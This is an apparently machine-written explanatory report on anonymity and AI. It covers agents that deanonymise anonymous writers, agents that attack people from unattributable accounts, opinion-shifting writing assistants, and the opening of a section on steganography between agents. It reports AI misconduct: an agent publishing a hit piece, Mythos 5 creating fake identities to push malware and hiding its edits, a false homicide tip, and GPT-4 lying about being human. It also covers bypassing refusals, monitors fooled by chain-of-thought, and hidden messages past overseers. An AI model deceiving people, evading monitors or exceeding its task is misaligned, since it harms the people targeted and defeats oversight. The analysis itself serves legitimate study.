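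A few studies have tried the method on text from people who did expect some anonymity. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Its AI interviewer had assured members of the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and found the publication behind six of them. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

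Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to go back to the participants for consent. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had only clarified the dataset's description.

Lermen and colleagues later counted nine identifications among 33 of the scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Both teams judged the matches themselves because no list of the participants' names is public. The 3.4 percent rate is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary person than the Hacker News results are, although it reflects only what these agents could find.

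Better evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026), which tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, but one of the researchers had co-chaired the conference programme and knew who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55 percent of the time from a single review, with no web search or list of candidates. With the conference's public list of reviewers, it named the reviewer 76 percent of the time on a sample of 2,000.

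Fable 5.2 evidently recognises people whose writing was in its training data. Researchers are unusually exposed because they publish a lot under their own names. On Reddit, the model gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and for 2 percent by people who hadn't posted there at all. The same skill could link someone's secret second account to their first, though naming an already public username exposes nobody. The model's stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether it is right. It was correct 87 percent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 percent or more.

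### What the platform can see

A forum's operator can notice when someone copies profiles in bulk. Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how fast outsiders can retrieve user data, look for automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures make it harder to search through all of a platform's users. They do little to protect a single target, because an agent that reads one person's posts makes no more requests than a human reader.

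They also come too late for text that others have copied. For their Reddit experiments, Lermen and colleagues used publicly circulating archives of comments, so Reddit's servers had no visit to log. Desai and colleagues didn't need an archive because the model had learned those people's writing in training, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from a trained model.

People can make themselves somewhat harder to identify by having an AI paraphrase their text before they post it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, this lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments from 17 to 10 percent. Removing names helps less. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of invented interviews based on real people, and at least one of their agents still identified the person in 85 percent of the interviews.

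### What the vendor can see, and when it refuses

The vendor receives the text and the instructions, but recruiters and marketers also pay every day to have profiles summarised, embeddings computed and candidates ranked. In the Hacker News test, a Google model computed the embeddings, xAI's Grok picked a candidate from the shortlist, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked the choice, so none of the three companies would have seen the whole attack in its own logs.

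Lermen and colleagues doubt that vendors can detect this kind of misuse. They are probably right when the customer has a single target. But a customer who submits tens of thousands of personal profiles for matching is easier to spot, and the vendor could at least ask what the profiles are for.

Refusals seem to depend heavily on how the user reaches the model. When Desai and colleagues sent 1,258 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2, it gave no answer to 14 through the developer interface and to 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vendors can therefore make their models refuse more often. However, Li got around refusals by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, and Lermen and colleagues write that they overcame agents' refusals with small changes to the prompt.

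Agents sometimes identify people without being asked to, which leaves no suspicious request to refuse. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one with identities and one without, that had exactly one person in common. The user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the two records in 77 percent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 13 percent. A privacy instruction in the system prompt cut these figures to 7 percent and zero. When users asked the agents to find a specific person, the instruction almost eliminated the links, but it also reduced the share of tasks Claude 4.5 completed from 99 to 45 percent. GPT-5's completion rate fell by only 5 points.

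A vendor that checks only final answers can also overestimate its safeguards. When Wen and Li told twelve agent configurations not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the runs in which the agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results, where anyone with access to the search record could read it.

### Copied data and a self-hosted model

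The vendor's controls do not apply when the operator downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public, and runs it on private hardware. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a study that used agents to identify people from simulated location records, notes that running the model locally leaves no vendor log and could also lower the cost per person. The operator can also remove the model's tendency to refuse.

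Attackers who host their own model don't necessarily identify fewer people. In Wen and Li's tests on 822 invented interviews, the five best configurations each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents searched the web, so a search company still received their queries. The more deliberate agents searched for the target's name in about a third of interviews or more. The search company could see that someone had looked up a name, but millions of people do that every day.

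An operator can also do without a search company. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) ran two open-weight models offline to guess who wrote research papers. In Wen and Li's tests, three open-weight models without web access identified 15 to 28 percent of the people using only what the models had learned in training. For now, the best vendor-hosted models are much better at this. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 55 percent of reviewers, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model Desai and colleagues tested, named 5 percent. Vendors that refuse such requests can therefore still withhold the most accurate tool for naming an author from a single text, but they have no such control over agents that search.

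If an operator copies anonymous posts and uses an offline model to identify who wrote them, the only record of the identification is on the operator's own machine. The writer may find out if somebody uses their real name, perhaps in a threatening email, but the sender need not reveal how they got it.

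## Agents that press or mislead people from unidentified accounts

An agent that researches a person can also publish what it finds. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun looked into a volunteer programmer's work and personal details, then published an article attacking him. Readers could see which account had posted the article but couldn't tell who ran the agent.

### A rejected code change

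Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had contributed to a surge of poor submissions, so the maintainers began to require a human who understood the code to vouch for any new contribution. Shambaugh describes what happened next in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and in three later posts, which the AI Incident Database has copied.

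An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers review code. The account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which Willison (2026) took as a sign of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh had written up the improvement as an exercise for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was routine under the project's rules.

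The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice, used his own code contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. It mixed personal information from the web with false details.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's article and not to his reply or the GitHub discussion. The count is informal, but it suggests that an attack can persuade readers who don't know who is behind it.

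The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, and the reporter apologised, but Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible for the agent's article.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

GitHub publicly shows what an account does and when. With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected this data for crabby-rathbun and published the result in his third post. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours into that period.

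One person could hardly keep that up, so the data is good evidence that software was running the account. It doesn't show whether the operator told the agent to attack, because the operator could have done that in one private message, and GitHub has no record of such messages. The data also doesn't show where the operator lived. Investigators can sometimes guess a time zone from an account's active hours, but much of this agent's activity was in reply to other people, and Shambaugh thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

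The agent's own statements didn't settle the matter either. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers, but it also claimed to have deployed itself.

Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Claimants could remain anonymous, but they had to prove that they controlled the agent by sending Shambaugh a unique key in a private message, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

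### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article, in a post on the agent's blog. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" and said its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work, so that the operator could follow along without getting messages. Shambaugh discusses this statement in his fourth post.

The operator mostly sent the agent messages of a few words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared, and said their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six more days.

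The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several vendors, so each vendor saw only part of what it did. A canary of the kind Chocron and colleagues propose might still have turned up in one vendor's logs.

The operator also published the file that defines the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls a soul document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own soul document, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

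Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Several clues favour the first explanation. The research and two long posts were completed too quickly for a person working by hand, and their style differed from that of the operator, who made spelling mistakes. The article also stayed online after the agent posted an apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog.

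But the evidence about the agent's instructions comes mainly from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own role. That person could have made up the soul document or sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours. Anthropic (2026) calls the incident a "real-world warning sign" of what autonomous agents may do to people who get in their way. That reading is probably right, but it depends heavily on that person's account, which outsiders can't check.

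Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### Fake accounts in a government test

In July 2026, another agent pressured a software maintainer, this time from several accounts at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, operated the agent. The institute had a full transcript of the agent's work, but for up to three days it did not know what the agent was doing.

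UK AISI was testing whether seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had switched off the vendors' safeguards against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

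In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched the maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

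The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner. Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, and together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved.

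Even a full list of the accounts would not have shown which agent did what. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so several agents could have acted under the same name.

Mythos 5's chain of thought was also misleading. It called the people the agent targeted "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation.

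With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They describe the model's behavior as a form of motivated reasoning, because the clearly invalid arguments they found always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

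An overseer who trusts the chain of thought may therefore mistake a real victim for a fictional one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six did so in at most 8 percent. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might act differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models almost never attacked, but they often suspected an alignment test, so it isn't clear how they would behave otherwise.

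### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips about unsolved killings for the Philadelphia police. The agent submitted the site's tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allows for anonymous tips.

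The police did not know about this until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Marking the tip as spam kept it from detectives, but did not amount to detecting that an AI had written it, since people send junk to tip lines too. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone tried to find out where the tip came from.

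According to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the agent sent it. The company was reviewing what its models had done in evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal.

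Anthropic was both the operator and the vendor, so a gap between two companies' records can't explain the delay. It could match the agent's task to the model calls without another company's help, but someone still had to read the relevant part of the log.

### Records that identify nobody

In all three cases, an outside party had a record of the agent's actions. The table compares those records with what the operator or vendor knew. The entries on what the platforms could see include details that websites normally keep, such as network addresses.

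| | MJ Rathbun | Mythos 5 test | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient could see | One account, its code and its articles | A code change, and accounts urging its approval | A tip with no name |
| Platform could see | Sign-up details, network addresses and all activity on GitHub | The same for each fake account | The form, and probably a network address |
| Only the operator or vendor could see | Instructions and private messages (operator), model calls split among several vendors | Full transcript and chain of thought | The assigned task and the transcript |
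| Time to identification | Six days to an anonymous statement, which gave no name | Up to 3 days for the institute to notice, up to 10 for the GitHub users to be told | 81 days |

Of the three recipients, Shambaugh had the most detailed public record: the agent's code, its timestamped comments and its attack. From these he could work out that he was dealing with software, but he could trace every entry only to an invented name. GitHub's private records might have revealed more about the operator, although someone who had already given the agent separate accounts may have left few useful details there.

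Identification came from the operator's side each time. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, the institute followed up an alert on its own network, Anthropic reviewed its own runs, and the Zurich researchers disclosed their Reddit accounts. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because if an operator stays silent, the recipient may never learn that an agent was involved. We therefore can't estimate from these cases how many other such accounts have gone unnoticed.

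### Account verification and its cost

Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, with platforms required to enforce them. A platform could do part of this by verifying people's identities before they can post or contribute.

Verification would have given GitHub the name of whoever registered crabby-rathbun, and a court could have ordered GitHub to disclose it. The name would not have shown whether that person had asked for the article.

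A separate identity check for each account would probably have made more difference in the institute's test. Mythos 5 would have found it much harder to pose as several people, and the maintainer would not have faced apparent support from strangers. The blog post *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* argues for authentication tied to a verified identity, because an account's age and the support of other accounts prove little. It also recommends watching for an unusual number of new identities that all support one disputed request, which a platform can do without learning anyone's name.

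Even ordinary sign-up checks stop some agents. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack in the simulated challenges, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle, not the harm the attack might do. In one run, it had failed to get an email account or pass the test GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that such models may attack more often where attacking is easier. Barriers to opening accounts therefore help, but only until the models learn to get past them.

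These checks also burden people who have good reasons to hide their names. Someone who saw a murder may not send a tip if the form requires an identity document. The police would then lose some true tips to block a false one that had already ended up in spam. Anonymity also protects whistleblowers, people hiding from a violent partner, and critics of governments that can force a platform to hand over names. A database of verified identities can also leak. These harms would fall on honest users, and a determined operator could still buy a verified account or pay someone else to register one.

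Anonymity may also have helped Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun's operator published the agent's instructions after Shambaugh had said that anyone claiming to be the operator could stay anonymous, and might have kept quiet if required to give their name. Shambaugh's request for a key shows that a person can prove control of an account without revealing who they are. Such proof wouldn't help a court find a defendant, but it is enough for an investigator who needs to know whether a claimed operator is genuine.

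Platforms could limit the burden by verifying people only for actions that can do a lot of damage, such as approving changes to widely used software. They could also leave the names with a trusted intermediary, as in the licence-plate scheme that Chan and his co-authors proposed. Matplotlib's rule was milder than either, requiring a human who understood the code but not proof of that person's identity. The rule kept the agent's code out of the library, but it could not protect Shambaugh from an article on the agent's own blog.

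## People who sign or carry out what an AI proposed

Matplotlib's rule puts the name of the human who submitted the code on every contribution, but that name doesn't show who thought of it. The same is true whenever a person acts on an AI's proposal. For example, someone might publish a post that a writing assistant drafted, a customer might buy what a chatbot recommended, or a hired worker might deliver a parcel for an agent. The record of the act is accurate but identifies only that person, who may believe the idea was their own.

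### Writing assistants with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue when they stopped typing for about 1.5 seconds. The researchers' software added a hidden instruction to the text before sending it to the model, so that one group got suggestions that social media is good for society and the other got suggestions that it is bad.

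Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the favourable group said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. This is a small effect by the usual standards, but it came from a single task of about six minutes.

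Laziness explains only part of the result. The assisted writers composed 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and 11.5 percent came entirely from the model. People who spent four to six minutes on their post also wrote more in line with the model's opinion, though the effect was larger among those who rushed.

Few participants noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30 percent of those who disagreed. Most people in both groups did not think the assistant had affected their argument. The split between the groups is approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked about prior opinions only after the task, when the assistant might already have changed participants' answers.

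A later experiment fixed this weakness. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies that Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant suggested text favouring testing ended up almost half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. Writing with the assistant therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments.

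In the second study, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had measured their opinions. Those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their opinions toward its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

About 30 percent of the assisted writers in the first study accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because these people selected themselves, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. But the selection probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none in 2026 may have started further from its position.

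Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that about three quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told the magazine that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That may be true, but the studies measured opinions only shortly after the task, so they do not show that the shift lasts until election day or changes anyone's vote.

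Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the second phase, on the kind of image the AI had got wrong, the error rate was 15 percent for people who had been warned, 24 percent for those who had not, and 6 percent for those who never had the AI's help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. An image has a correct answer that people can check, and a chatbot's messages are visibly separate from the user's own. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of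 the writer's own sentence, which may make its influence harder to resist.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they had used an opinionated AI writing assistant, and replayed the session on screen to prompt their memory. Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say, and the writers switched from thinking to judging the suggestions. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading", said one. They tended to keep suggestions they agreed with, or merely didn't disagree with, and felt in control because they could always delete them. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

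Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The topics that appeared in a writer's suggestions strongly predicted the topics of the finished post, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Some of this link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continues whatever the writer has already typed.

### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

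In all these writing experiments, a vendor could have found the bias by reading the hidden instruction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested assistants that had no such instruction. They asked 1,501 adults in Britain to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. A 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the participant's notes, the participant's paragraph, or only a number showing how much they agreed with the proposal.

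Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it in only 23 percent of cases, usually very little, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no effort.

About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, then judged the writers from their paragraphs. With the AI's help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. The study did not measure whether the writers changed their minds. The harm it concerns, which differs from the one in the autocomplete experiments, is that a person can publish a stronger opinion than they hold.

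Warnings didn't work here either. Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up about these distortions, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position also didn't help. The exaggeration fell by about half when the model produced several drafts and the researchers used the one that a specially trained model predicted would distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI's version in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, so companies that sell writing assistants have a reason not to use this method.

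Nobody could spot a shift of 4.5 points by reading a single paragraph. The researchers could measure it only because each participant had also written a version without help. In everyday use that version doesn't exist, so neither the writer nor anyone who reads the published text has anything to compare it with.

### Errands for an agent

An agent can also pay a person to act for it. In the best-known case, a test in early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 used the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to ask a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) reprinted the exchange. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

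The testers gave the model a lot of help. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* says that they supplied a debit card with a balance of $250, and that the model's only initial task was to get a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The Alignment Research Center's own record of the test shows that when the model met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, a researcher replaced this reasoning with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a cover story when challenged, but poor evidence that it would have thought of hiring someone.

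In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people directly. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that the site soon claimed more than 500,000 registered workers, that humans wrote some of the requests, and that some tasks were nonsense, probably posted to feed the hype. The company says its live projects include an AI-managed laundromat. A reporter who looked for work on the site earned nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

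Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, through either the site's programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. A person may have been operating that software, but some of it behaved like an agent working alone. The busiest such account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

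The listings offered 12,049 places for workers. One table in the paper gives the share filled as 0.8 percent, while another of its counts implies about 2.4 percent. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. Software did use the marketplace, but in its first weeks most people who applied for jobs there didn't get them.

Workers could not tell whether a client was a person or software. The site labelled the client "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from software. One automated service posted seven listings that asked workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to an address where a program collected them. If a worker made the call, the organisation's phone records would show a call from an ordinary person.

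The site could easily have given workers a better label, because its account numbers already showed which listings were posted by software and which in a browser. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend mandatory disclosure of the client's type. Their seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspicious, with one false alarm. That result is probably too optimistic, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points to a harder problem, which is that a harmful job can consist of several tasks that each look harmless.

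By 31 May, some clients carried an agent label. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The sites' labels linked 72 listings to an agent or bot, under only 20 displayed names, and 676 to a human. More than half of the 779 had been cancelled. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty, and still were in August. YeckehZaare saw only the listings, not the work or the payments, and warns that the labels can't be used to tell who designed or supervised a task.

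About 31 percent of the same listings required proof of identity from workers, and 37 percent required a photograph. A completed errand may thus leave a detailed record of the worker and almost nothing reliable about the client. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent has no legal identity, so the contract must belong to the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform, and that the law has not yet settled which.

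### Messages that users sent and regretted

Most people who act on an AI's advice get it in an ordinary chat. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic.

The researchers used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to the researchers. A small model first discarded chats that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and wrote a short description of what had happened. The software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, without long quotations, for the researchers to read.

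Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered if they come to believe something false, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly rates the potential for each kind of distortion. The last column of the table counts chats with signs that the distortion occurred, such as a user who expressed regret or acted on a false belief.

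| Distortion | Example | Chats with severe potential | Chats with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user lets the AI decide who is in the right | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user sends messages that the AI has scripted | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.018 percent of 100 million daily conversations would be 18,000 a day. About 8 percent of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of chats on software development.

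In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives and then regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". Several of these messages led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the sender. The recipient would have seen a message from a familiar account and had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had worded it.

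Anthropic could identify these cases only because the users came back to the same chat and complained. Someone who sends the draft and closes the window leaves the same transcript as someone who throws it away. Anthropic doesn't learn whether the user edited the message, what the recipient did, or whether the user would have written much the same without help. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who expressed regret in a new chat.

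For these reasons, the researchers consider their figures a likely lower bound. That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also inflate the figures. If it wrongly flagged a regretted action in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018 percent. In the researchers' checks, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

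User ratings would be a poor substitute for this analysis. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Approval was well below average only when users had acted or judged in ways they later regretted.

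In 2025, people on forums such as Reddit and LessWrong also described chatbot users who posted long messages that their chatbots had written, some of them meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. These accounts are weak evidence of anything beyond the posts themselves, because the people who collected them found the most striking examples and had no count of ordinary users for comparison. They usually couldn't see the chats either, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had proposed the post or the user had asked for it, perhaps as a game. The Claude study is slightly firmer evidence of a related pattern, in which some users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed went on to send confrontational messages or prepare public announcements.

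### Monitoring advice that people freely take

Taking advice is normally legitimate. People sign letters their lawyers drafted and follow their doctors' recommendations, and nobody thinks the record should name someone else. A monitor that flagged every accepted AI draft would mostly flag people who got the help they wanted, including many writing in a second language.

A vendor could instead compare many of its model's drafts with the users' notes they were based on and check whether the drafts consistently lean one way. Röttger and colleagues trained models to predict how extreme a paragraph will seem to readers, which suggests that a vendor could automate much of this. Clio would let the vendor do so without employees reading anyone's messages. But software still has to process intimate conversations, and the vendor chooses what it looks for, so a vendor or a government could use a similar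 system to track users' political opinions. And because the privacy protection leaves only summaries of thousands of chats, the recipient of one hurtful message couldn't use the results to find out who worded it.

Provenance marks are part of the text itself. A model can favour certain words according to a secret pattern, too slightly for readers to notice, and anyone with the key can later test for it. The European Union's marking duty gives vendors a reason to adopt such marks. A mark would probably survive in most paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study, because the writers changed so little. It becomes unreliable when the text is short or someone rewrites it.

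A mark also shows that a person copied the AI's text, not that the AI influenced them. The autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions would have published unmarked posts, even though their opinions had shifted. Someone who only had their grammar corrected might publish a marked one. A signature, a purchase or a phone call to a library contains no AI-written text to mark.

To measure influence itself, a vendor would have to run a randomised experiment with different versions of an assistant. This is how the autocomplete researchers found an effect that most of their participants denied. The vendor could compare the drafts on its own servers, but it would have to ask users what they later sent, bought or signed. It would also need their consent, as the anger over the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed. Volunteers may be more alert than other users. The experiment could show, for instance,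 that an assistant makes complaints angrier on average, but not whether a particular user would otherwise have sent a calmer one.

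## Hidden messages between agents

Agents can use steganography to hide a message in text that an overseer reads in full. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists, steganography conceals the message's existence.

### The prisoners and the warden

Researchers usually introduce steganography with the prisoners' problem, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) does. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described it in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will stop the exchange at any sign of a plot. Their letters must carry the plan while looking innocent to the warden. With AI, the prisoners are two agents and the warden is whoever monitors them.

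In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the warden's job into a statistical test. The warden receives a text and has to decide whether it is ordinary or carries a message. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary text is x, and Q(x) the probability that a text with a hidden message is x. The difference between the two distributions is their divergence, or relative entropy:

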